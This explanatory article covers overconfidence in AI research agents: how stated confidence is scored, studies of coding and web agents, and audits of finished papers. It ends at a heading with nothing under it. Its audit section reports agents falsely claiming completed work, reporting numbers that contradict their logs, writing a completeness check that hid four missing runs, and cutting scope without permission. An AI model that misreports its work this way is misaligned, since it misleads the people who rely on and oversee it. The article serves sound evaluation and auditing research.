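# Overconfidence in AI Research Agents and How to Correct It

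## What it means for a research agent to be overconfident

A research agent is a system built on a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) that carries out one or more stages of research and chooses its own next step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists the stages as generating ideas, reviewing literature, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, and drafting and reviewing the manuscript. Some agents handle a single stage, such as proposing hypotheses, while others go all the way from an idea to a finished paper. Someone who prompts a chatbot once and then chooses every next step themselves is not using a research agent.

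An agent is overconfident when its output expresses more certainty than its results support. Readers can rarely redo the work, so they rely on the stated certainty to decide which findings to use, which to check and which to ignore. If that certainty is wrong, they check the wrong findings.

### Where the confidence appears

Agents express confidence as a stated probability, as a numerical range, or through the wording of a claim, sometimes all in one piece of work. A claim is any single statement in the output that could turn out true or false. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain planned changes to a model that predicts how molecules behave in laboratory assays. One change let the model consider more of the structure around each atom. Before anyone opened the results, the agent filled in a card for each change with a probability that it would help,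 ranges for the size of its effects, and a written explanation of why it should work.

The numbers on such a card are easy to score once the experiment has run. The prose is harder to score because "suggests", "shows" and "establishes" express different degrees of certainty without giving a percentage. In a finished paper, the wording is often the only indication of confidence that a reader gets.

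### Three faults that share one name

Psychologists met the same muddle when they studied people. In 2008 Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, pointed out that researchers had been using one word for several different things. One is overestimation: a student who thinks she got five answers right on a ten-question quiz, and got three, has overestimated her score. Another is overprecision, which shows up when people give ranges. Asked for the length of the Nile as a range that they are 90% sure of, people give ranges that are too narrow, and across studies such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. (Moore and Healy also discuss overplacement, the belief that one is better than others, which has little bearing on whether to trust an agent's findings.)

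Their formal version treats a belief as a probability distribution over all the scores the student might have got. Overestimation means the centre of the distribution is too high, and overprecision means the distribution is too narrow. Either can happen without the other. For example, an agent could underestimate how much a change will help and still give far too narrow a range around its low guess.

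Overestimation and overprecision can't be distinguished on a single question with two possible answers, though. Moore and Healy's example is a quiz item asking whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who is too sure they answered correctly is overrating both their performance and the precision of their knowledge. So it makes sense to speak of overestimation when an agent gives probabilities of success or truth, and of overprecision when it gives ranges.

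Ding and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on a system called EviBound as a clear case of overestimation in research. An agent running on prompts alone claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none passed verification. Eight tasks is a small sample, and a task can fail verification without being worthless, but a gap this large is hard to interpret charitably.

People can overestimate how well they did without being vain. On Moore and Healy's account, they have only a rough sense of their performance, so their guess falls between the score they expected and the score they got. Someone who expected five out of ten on a quiz and got two will, on average, guess between two and five. After an easy quiz, the same process produces underestimation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in language models, with the most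 overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones. Whether the cause is the same in models as in people is an open question. If the pattern carries over to research, overestimation should be worst on problems where most ideas fail.

Ning and colleagues found overprecision in a second set of experiments, on 24 public prediction tasks. A language model forecast how much a given change to the learning procedure would help, with a range meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time. The ranges contained it between 45.8% and 53.5% of the time, depending on what supporting text the model received. Giving the model the agent's explanation cards made the ranges about 21% wider on average, but the extra width was in the wrong places, and the ranges contained 49.3% of outcomes, against 51.4% without the cards. In contrast, Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment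 Effects in Economics?*, found that 80% ranges from five of six models contained the reported result 74.7% to 82.9% of the time, close to the intended rate.

The last fault, overclaiming, means stating a conclusion more strongly than the evidence supports. *Stateful Discovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) calls it overinterpretation, a term taken from studies of how medical researchers report their trials, and illustrates it with data on reading and dyslexia. The measurements show directly that dyslexic readers read more slowly. A fitted model that attributes part of the extra time to a delay at the start of reading goes further, but it still rests on the data. An agent would be overclaiming if it asserted that a non-native language background makes the difficulty worse without first establishing that the groups faced comparable tasks.

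Unlike claims with the other two faults, an overclaim may be true. A non-native background may make dyslexia harder to cope with. The fault is that the claim goes further than the analysis supports, so finding it requires checking the analysis, not just counting which claims later held up.

### Scoring stated probabilities

An agent is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that claims given 80% are true 80% of the time. If an agent gives 90% to each of ten claims and six are true, its average confidence (90%) exceeds its accuracy (60%) by 30 percentage points. Michael and colleagues define overconfidence as this signed difference, average confidence minus accuracy. Across their question sets, models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

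A signed average can hide errors that cancel out, such as overconfidence on hard claims and underconfidence on easy ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) deals with this by grouping claims by confidence, taking the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Michael and colleagues use ten equal groups plus one for answers given exactly 100%. In the example, all ten claims fall into one group, so the ECE is 0.30. Because ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence.

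The Brier score is the mean squared difference, across claims, between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. At a stated 90%, the six true claims each contribute (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the four false ones each contribute 0.9² = 0.81. The sum is 3.30, and dividing by the ten claims gives a Brier score of 0.33. If the agent had said 60% every time, the true claims would contribute 0.16 each and the false ones 0.36 each, for a score of 0.24.

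If a claim has probability p of holding and the agent states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). In the example, the first term is 0.3² = 0.09 and the second is 0.24, which add up to 0.33. The agent controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. This makes the method a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. Absolute error lacks this property. With p at 0.6, an agent that says 60% has an expected absolute error of 0.48, while one that says 100% has an expected error of 0.40, so the method rewards exaggeration.

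Ning and colleagues score ranges with the interval score, a proper scoring rule for which lower is better. For an 80% range, the score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If an agent's 80% range for a gain is 1 to 2 points and the true gain is 3, the score is 1 + 10 = 11. A range of 0 to 4 would have scored 4. If the true gain had been 1.5, the narrow range would have scored 1 and the wide range 4. The penalty for missing rises with the confidence claimed, so for a 99% range the distance is multiplied by 200 instead of ten.

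If an agent gives ten claims a 90% chance each and only six hold, that is strong evidence that the agent is overconfident, but ten claims are too few to show precisely how overconfident. If the claims are independent and each really has a 90% chance, six or fewer will hold only about 1% of the time. If each has a 75% chance, six or fewer will hold about 22% of the time.

### Calibration without discrimination

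The base rate is the share of cases in which the claim holds, 60% in the example. An agent that always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which claims to follow up, because it lacks discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher scores than false ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table compares four invented agents, each with ten claims, six of which are true.

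| What the agent states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every claim | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for every claim | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 99% for the six true claims, 95% for the four false ones | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 80% for five claims, of which four hold; 40% for five, of which two hold | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The agent in the third row has the worst calibration and the worst Brier score of the four, but its scores separate true claims from false ones perfectly. Its "95%" means "false", so a reader who knew this could still use its scores, and adjusting them afterward would correct them. No adjustment can fix the scores of the agent in the second row, because they don't distinguish one claim from another. The Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to separate true claims from false ones, which is why the fourth agent has the best score. But a Brier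 score alone doesn't show which of the two is lacking, so it should be reported with the other two measures.

Something close to the second row occurs in real research. In another of Ning and colleagues' experiments, an agent chose changes to small machine-learning systems from a catalogue and made 111 explicit predictions about whether they would help or hurt. It predicted improvement 109 times, and 65 of the 111 predictions were correct. Predicting improvement every time would have been correct 64 times (58%), so the agent showed almost no discrimination between changes that helped and changes that hurt. Only stated probabilities could show whether it also overestimated its changes, because an agent that gave every change a 58% chance of helping would also have predicted improvement every time.

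### Uncertainty that evidence can and cannot remove

Low confidence can be correct. Statisticians often call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from missing information and more evidence would remove it, and aleatory if it would remain however much evidence of the same kind came in.

Michael and colleagues built a test in which the second kind has a known size. The test gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached, then asks it to guess the age of death and estimate the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables supply the correct probabilities. Even the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average, and the eleven models scored between 48.4% and 54.5%. More study of life tables could raise a model's average to 56.8% but no higher.

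Uncertainty is irreducible only relative to some body of evidence, and researchers can often collect more. For example, a study's reported effect differs from the true effect partly because of who happened to be in the sample. In Vivalt's forecasts of economics experiments, the mean squared error of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 0.0236 on the studies with usable standard errors, and it fell to 0.0145 after Vivalt subtracted the part due to sampling. No forecaster could have predicted that part, which was nearly two fifths of the measured error, but a larger study would have reduced it.

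An agent that chooses its own next step needs to know whether its uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory, and it cannot tell which from a bare "60%". Another experiment or a longer literature search is worth doing if the uncertainty is epistemic, but if it is aleatory, the agent should report the 60% and move on, or redesign the study.

### Why research is harder than question answering

Most of what is known about confidence in language models comes from questions with answer keys. Research differs from answering such questions in several ways, one of which is that it takes more steps. A conclusion may depend on a literature search, a choice of data, some code, a statistical test and an interpretation, and an error in any of them can invalidate it. If a conclusion requires ten steps to be right, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the conclusion is sound about 60% of the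 time. An agent could therefore be well calibrated on each step and still be overconfident in the conclusion.

Known answers are also scarce. In mathematics, a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, can certify a result, but most fields have nothing like it. Vivalt worked with studies that had registered their plans in advance, which is close to the best case in social science. Her procedure drew 14,103 forecasting questions from the plans behind 39 papers. She could match 5,307 of them to a reported result, and 1,459 remained after conversion to a common scale and the other checks. Where no plan exists and nobody has run the experiment, there may be no claims to score, and calibration can't be measured without outcomes.

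Agents can also choose their own questions. To study this, Chen and colleagues took 40 existing data-analysis tasks, removed the question and target answer from each, and left agents to find something worth claiming. Because there was no longer an answer key, they had a second language model rate each claim from 1 to 5 for how well the evidence supported it and, separately, for how much it added to understanding. They checked samples of the ratings against two human experts and found reasonable agreement. But the support ratings don't show whether a claim is true, because a well-supported claim can still be false.

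Past results are also less useful when an agent chooses its own questions. An agent's 80% accuracy on assigned questions is weak evidence of its accuracy on questions it picked because something in the data looked striking, since striking patterns include many flukes. Similarly, if an agent tries twenty analyses and reports the best one, the share of its reported claims that are true may be far below the share on the tasks used to test it. Using a track record to correct new confidence scores assumes that the old cases resemble the new ones (strictly, that they are exchangeable), and an agent that sets its own agenda can break that assumption with every new question.

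## Measuring whether stated confidence matches success

To find out whether an agent's confidence is warranted, an evaluator must, in this order, define success, ask the agent for its probability of succeeding, check the outcome independently, and compare the probability with the outcome.

### The procedure

Evaluators have to define success before the run because many outputs succeed in some respects and fail in others. For example, a change to a program might fix the reported bug but break another feature. An evaluator who decides afterward whether that counts as success can make the same agent look well or badly calibrated.

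The definition of success also has to match the question the agent answers. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) asks agents at every step for the probability that the whole task will succeed, rather than whether the current step is correct, because a long task has many valid routes and several next steps may be equally good.

Next, the evaluator chooses when to ask the agent for its estimate. An agent has more evidence at the end of a task than at the start, so estimates from different points need separate scores. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* warns that a pooled score mixes foresight with differences in run progress and task difficulty. An agent can get a good AUROC by giving high probabilities to easy tasks and low ones to hard tasks, even if it can't tell which of its attempts at the same task will work.

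An evaluator can simply ask the agent for its confidence. *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, asks for an explanation, an exact answer, and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Some replies will lack a usable score, so the evaluator needs to decide in advance how to count them. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* counts them as 50%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a question-answering test, leaves out questions that a model refuses to answer, so its scores for GPT-5 Nano are based on only 488 of 600 responses.

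The outcome should come from something the agent can't influence, such as hidden tests, an answer key or a completed experiment. The evaluator can then compute overconfidence, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. ECE depends on how the evaluator groups the estimates. *LoHoSearch* uses five groups, while Michael and colleagues used eleven. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, instead reports a root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared gap across groups. With the same groups, this error is never smaller than the ECE, so a figure of 40 on one benchmark and 30 on another may not reflect a real difference in calibration.

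Every reported score also needs a confidence interval. A common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the original tasks, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score each time. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval. If the agent attempted each task several times, the evaluator should resample whole tasks rather than individual attempts, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

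### A test on 100 coding tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure with coding agents. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that require changing, on average, 107 lines of code across four files. One agent wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code) for each task, and the patch counted as a success if it passed the benchmark's tests. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability of success. It could read files but not run the tests.

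The second agent gave estimates before the first agent started, when it saw only the task and the existing code, and again after 25%, 50% and 75% of the first agent's steps. It also reviewed the finished patch in two ways. In the ordinary review, it judged whether the patch was correct. In the other, it was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model and true success rate | Estimate | Overconfidence (points) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
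|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the work | 35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | After, ordinary review | 39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | After, bug search | 26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the work | 77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After, ordinary review | 55 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After, bug search | 40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the work | 37 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
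| | After, ordinary review | 34 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | After, bug search | 20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

In the ordinary review, the models estimated the chance of success at an average of 73%, 77% and 61%, while the true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

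Each model's uncorrected estimates had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast equal to its success rate. For GPT, stating 35% for every task would have scored 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23, better than any of GPT's own methods. The constant forecast would also have beaten every method for Gemini, with a score of 0.17, and for Claude, with 0.20.

Estimates made before the work ranked tasks by likelihood of success slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished patch, even though the agent had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. On one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the right setting name might be impossible to find without outside documentation. After reading a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

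Asking for estimates during the work didn't help much either. Between the first and last checkpoints, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17% and GPT's from 67% to 47%, but the estimates fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Claude's fell more on the successes (46 points against 38). GPT's ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 over the same period because its average estimate moved closer to the true success rate, but its AUROC stayed at 0.53. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

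### Looking for bugs, and combining estimates

The bug search gave the best calibration of the three main methods for every model. In one case, a patch meant to make a new book identifier appear in search results failed. The ordinary reviewer had seen a sensible one-line addition and given it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer searching for bugs followed the code further, noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. The bug search took about twice as many steps as the ordinary review and cost $0.52 a task instead of $0.23.

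Lowering an overconfident agent's estimates improves its calibration even if the agent has learned nothing about which patches are bad. The bug search seems to have done only this for GPT, lowering its estimates by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones. Recalibrating GPT's ordinary reviews after the fact took almost no effort and brought its ECE down to 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on failed tasks than on successful ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude), as expected if the reviewers were finding real bugs, though neither difference was statistically significant.

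Kaddour and colleagues also tried combining the estimates from before and after the work. Compared with the ordinary review alone, using the lower estimate reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude, but barely changed it for Gemini. Using the higher estimate gave both GPT and Claude their best AUROC (0.68 and 0.65) and their worst overconfidence (44 and 46 points). So the best combination may depend on whether the reader wants a ranking or a probability.

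Agreement between models was a poor guide to whether their predictions were right. If an estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, then before starting work, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, so nearly all of the shared predictions must have been of success, but most attempts at those tasks failed. With the bug search, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

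The models' overconfidence doesn't seem to come only from favouring their own work. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches higher than Gemini's (74% against 51%), but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own (91% against 72%). All four averages were too high.

### What 100 tasks can show

The standard error of a success rate, the typical size of its sampling error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of tasks. For GPT's 35% on 100 tasks, it is 4.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 26% to 44%. GPT's average estimate of 73% is far above that interval. The gaps for Gemini and Claude are also many times larger than their standard errors, so there is little doubt that all three models overestimated their success on tasks like these.

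The AUROC differences are much less certain. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 afterward (0.46 to 0.70). AUROC compares successful tasks with failed ones, so the smaller group limits its precision, and Gemini succeeded only 22 times. The early estimates ranked tasks better for all three models, but even if timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would all favor the same timing a quarter of the time.

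The models are also out of date, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each released newer ones. All 100 tasks involved code, and tests determined success, so the results are a better guide to an agent's programming than to its interpretation of an experiment.

### Agents that search the web

Web-research agents search and read pages until they can answer a question, which is closer to a literature search. The best-known test of them is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. *BrowseConf* (2025) found that, on answers given with 90% to 94% confidence, the most accurate model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was right only 53% of the time. Confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones than at predicting how often the agents would be right. Almost no answers given with less than 70% confidence were right, and those given with more than 95% were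 right at more than twice the overall rate.

Newer agents show the same combination. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models (which anyone can download), including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, on questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam. Each agent stated its confidence at every step. Halfway through, average confidence was 77% and the eventual success rate was 31%. By the end, confidence had fallen to 65% and ECE had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34. The final ECE equals the gap between average confidence and success, so no group of estimates was underconfident on average.

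Confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85, but no measure taken halfway through did better than 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit switch to a new approach, and runs averaged 8.5 switches. An agent looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador might be 70% confident in a search that it abandons two steps later, so the 70% indicates little about the final answer. Treating a final confidence below 90% as a warning caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged did fail.

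These agents ranked their finished work much better than the agents tested by Kaddour and colleagues, which had an AUROC of at most 0.58 after the ordinary review. It is unclear why. Coding alone doesn't explain the gap, because three of the models reached 0.79 to 0.87 at the end of a set of command-line tasks. The two experiments used different tasks and models, and in one the agent rated its own work as it went along, while in the other a separate agent read the result.

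Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 300 questions that required searching Korean websites. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate at 46%, but its calibration error was 32%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 30% correctly and had a calibration error of 18%. GLM-5.1 was about as accurate as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its calibration error was 27%.

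Searching the web may make models too confident. *Look It Up* (2025) found that web search improved models' accuracy but made their calibration worse. With search, GPT-5 mini's calibration error and Brier score both more than doubled. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) also attributes web agents' overconfidence to retrieval, and finds that a tool's effect on calibration depends on the type of tool. A page on the right topic can look like support even if it doesn't contain the answer.

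### Expert-level questions

Humanity's Last Exam, published in early 2025, covers subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Models at the time typically answered fewer than 10% of its questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80%. Newer models do better. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 46% with a calibration error of 51%, GPT-5.4 Pro scores 44% with an error of 38%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 36% with an error of 47%. The highest-ranked entry scores 55% with an error of 39%, and the lowest error on the leaderboard is 20%.

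These errors probably overstate how overconfident models are on ordinary expert questions. A question could enter the exam only if several leading models of the time got it wrong, which partly selected for questions that models answer confidently but incorrectly. Some of the answer key was also wrong, so correct, confident answers to those questions counted as overconfidence. A continually corrected version of the exam now exists for this reason.

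*ConfidenceBench* shows the change between generations more directly because it gives each model the same 200 questions three times. The Brier score fell from 0.191 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.149 for Opus 4.5 and 0.103 for Opus 4.6, close to the one human tester's 0.105. But ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.141 before falling to 0.069. So Opus 4.5's Brier score improved because it answered more questions correctly, and only Opus 4.6 was better calibrated than Opus 4.1.

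*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 on logical proofs for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest in its comparison. Opus was only 41% accurate, so calibration seems to be partly a separate skill from accuracy.

### Forecasts of experiments

An agent that decides which experiments to run needs to predict how they will turn out. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with pairs of competing ideas from published AI papers. Given two methods and a set of benchmarks, the model had to predict which method would win on more of the benchmarks. Off-the-shelf models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing on the 1,585 test pairs. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a paper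 search tool reached 77% accuracy.

On a subset of 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system scored 64%, against 49% for the majority vote of five human experts. It also picked 21 of 33 winners (64%) among unpublished ideas, although a coin toss would do at least that well about 8% of the time. These models are now old, but training still seems to matter, since *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small trained models match or beat frontier models at a similar task. Wen and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so their results don't show whether the system's confidence in a pick indicated how likely it was to be right.

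*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models descriptions of 405 physics, chemistry and biology experiments from papers published after March 2025, and asked them to predict the results without web access. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment. Their predictions were right 14% to 26% of the time, similar to human experts at about 20%.

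Neither rating tracked the models' accuracy, which stayed near 20% whatever the rating. The experts' accuracy, by contrast, rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models were also more accurate on the experiments that the humans rated as predictable, so some outcomes were easier to foresee, but the models couldn't tell which ones. This is a failure of discrimination, so recalibrating the ratings wouldn't fix it.

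The models tested included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which all have successors. Newer models may be better calibrated, at least in social science. In Vivalt's test, which included GPT-6 Astra, most models gave 80% ranges that contained the true value about 80% of the time. On EDB-Bio, a benchmark of biological evidence, models were underconfident instead.

### How the measurement goes wrong

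Many evaluations use a language model as a judge to decide whether the agent succeeded. Suppose an agent states 80% confidence in each of 100 claims, and 60 are true. If the judge accepts all 60 true claims and half of the 40 false ones, the measured success rate is 80%, and the agent appears perfectly calibrated even though it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The risk is greatest when the same mistakes convince both the agent and the judge. In the coding experiment, for example, 72% of the ordinary reviewers' estimates for failed patches were 70% or higher. If those reviewers had decided what counted as success, most of the failures would have passed.

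Judge models are less likely to err when they only compare a short answer with a key, as in the web-search tests and Humanity's Last Exam. For the longer answers in their test, Sehwag and colleagues replaced one judge model with another and found no significant difference in accuracy. That is reassuring, but both models could make the same mistakes.

Simpler graders can fail too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had agents answer 41 questions about invented financial documents, and the grader checked whether each reply contained the expected answer. An audit found that several conclusions depended on that grader and that two of the questions were faulty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the choice of success measure can change which method of estimating uncertainty ranks best.

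Another problem is that calibration depends on the base rate of success. An agent that gives 70% to everything is well calibrated on tasks where it succeeds 70% of the time and overconfident by 40 points where it succeeds 30% of the time, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Shifts of this size are common. GPT-5.5's reported accuracy is 84% on the original BrowseComp and 46% on the Korean version. Sánchez also gave models an easy chart-reading quiz, on which Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident, with 89% average confidence and 97% accuracy. Evaluators should therefore report the success rate on the same tasks with any calibration figure, and measure calibration again when the tasks change.

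Finally, evaluators tend to score tasks that are easy to check, so they rarely include claims without a ready test or answer key. If an agent is more overconfident about those claims, the published figures will understate its overconfidence. A partial remedy is to pay experts to check a random sample of claims from the agent's actual output, including those that are hard to check. With 100 claims, the standard error on the share that hold would be at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect overestimation as large as that in the coding experiment.

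## Checking whether conclusions follow from the evidence

An evaluator can score stated probabilities of success against outcomes, but most research reports don't include these probabilities. A reader can still check whether the agent had grounds for a claim such as "label noise caused the drop in accuracy". To do so, the reader needs the agent's code, data, logs and trace (the running record of its reasoning, tool calls and their results).

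### How to audit a run

The auditor begins by listing the claims, and one sentence can contain several. Suppose an agent writes: "We trained the model with five random seeds, and the new loss function raised accuracy by 2 points because it reduces overfitting." The agent has claimed that it completed five training runs, that accuracy rose by 2 points, and that reduced overfitting caused the increase. Any of these could be false while the others are true.

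Next, the auditor traces each claim to the result behind it. The logs should show five finished runs, and the logged scores should give a difference of 2 points. The explanation needs its own evidence, such as a comparison of training and test error under the old and new loss functions. If the agent never made that comparison, the explanation is a guess, and presenting it as a finding is an overclaim.

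Finally, the auditor asks whether a contrary result would have changed the claim. If the agent would have credited reduced overfitting even if the gap between training and test error had widened, the measurement gave the claim no support. The auditor can sometimes tell from the trace, for instance when the agent recorded its beliefs and wrote down beforehand what would count against them. Otherwise someone has to change the data and run the agent again.

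| Kind of claim | What should lie behind it | Contrary-result question |
|---|---|---|
| Work done ("we ran five seeds") | Logs of five finished runs | Would the agent's check have caught a missing run? |
| Result ("accuracy rose by 2 points") | Logged scores and the code that averaged them | Would the report have shown a fall? |
| Earlier literature ("others found the same") | A passage in the cited paper | Would the agent have cited a paper that found the opposite? |
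| Explanation ("because it reduces overfitting") | An experiment on which rival explanations predict different outcomes | Would the agent have dropped the explanation if a rival's prediction had come true? |

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) describes a run that passes the tracing step but fails the contrary-result question. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included only one of the settings for those families. The model then wrote a program to confirm that every planned run had finished. The program took its list of runs from the launch script instead of the plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. An auditor tracing the claim of completeness would find genuine output from a working program, but that program would have reported full completion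 no matter what the launch script had left out.

### Audits of finished work

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener and colleagues (2025) had scientists audit a sample of statements written by the agent of the same name, which analyses datasets and reads literature over long runs. The scientists marked each statement as supported, refuted or unsure. When a scientist was unsure because a statement was malformed or incomplete, the team clarified it and asked the scientist to decide again. This leaves fewer statements unresolved, but the scientist may then judge a better statement than the one in the report. An audit for overclaiming should record a statement that is too vague to check as a separate fault.

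*Into the Unknown* audits whole papers. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own work and set the conditions for a good follow-up. Nine agents each attempted all 15 with no time limit, and a grading agent compared each of the 135 resulting papers with its code and logs. No paper met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it hadn't done.

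| Agent (15 papers each) | Passed the integrity check | Numbers contradicted the evidence | False claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

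Claude Opus 5 made 11 false claims of completed work, and Opus 5.5 made 2. That drop is too large to attribute to chance, so this kind of overclaiming does seem to be falling in at least one line of models. The pass rates make the models' conduct look worse than it was, because a single failed item fails the whole paper. Opus 5.5 passed 90% of the individual integrity items, but only 4 of its 15 papers passed.

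The grading agent was built on GPT-6 Astra, which also ranked first, so it may have favoured its own work. Lee and colleagues compared the grader with the scientists who had set the problems. It agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, and with about 80% of the weaknesses they would have raised as reviewers. Because the comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, it shows that the grader catches many faults that experts see, but not how often it reports faults that experts would reject. The comparison also included no papers from Astra, so it didn't test whether the grader favours them.

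The team also read 64 of the traces themselves. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, as Fable 5 did with its 41 runs. In 34, it had noticed an unmet requirement and carried on without trying to fix it, and in 21 it had cut the scope of the work without permission. Only the lenient checking is overconfidence in itself, because an agent that drops half the experiments and reports that it did so hasn't overclaimed.

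Completed engineering work can easily be mistaken for an answer to the research question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing, and had the papers' original authors grade the output. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show why an auditor should separate claims about what work was done from claims about what it established. In both cases, a log full of completed experiments would have been accurate despite the lack of progress.

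*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with a chain of six agents. Three failed, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a venue that requires AI systems as first authors. One of six recurring faults was "overexcitement", meaning that the agents declared success despite obvious failures. For example, they treated an error of exactly zero, which usually points to a bug, as confirmation of a hypothesis. The human researchers toned down the claims in the accepted paper, so its acceptance is weak evidence that the agents could judge their own results. The agents ran on 2025 models, and the paper covers four projects and does not count how often each fault occurred.

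### Evidence that agents gather and then ignore

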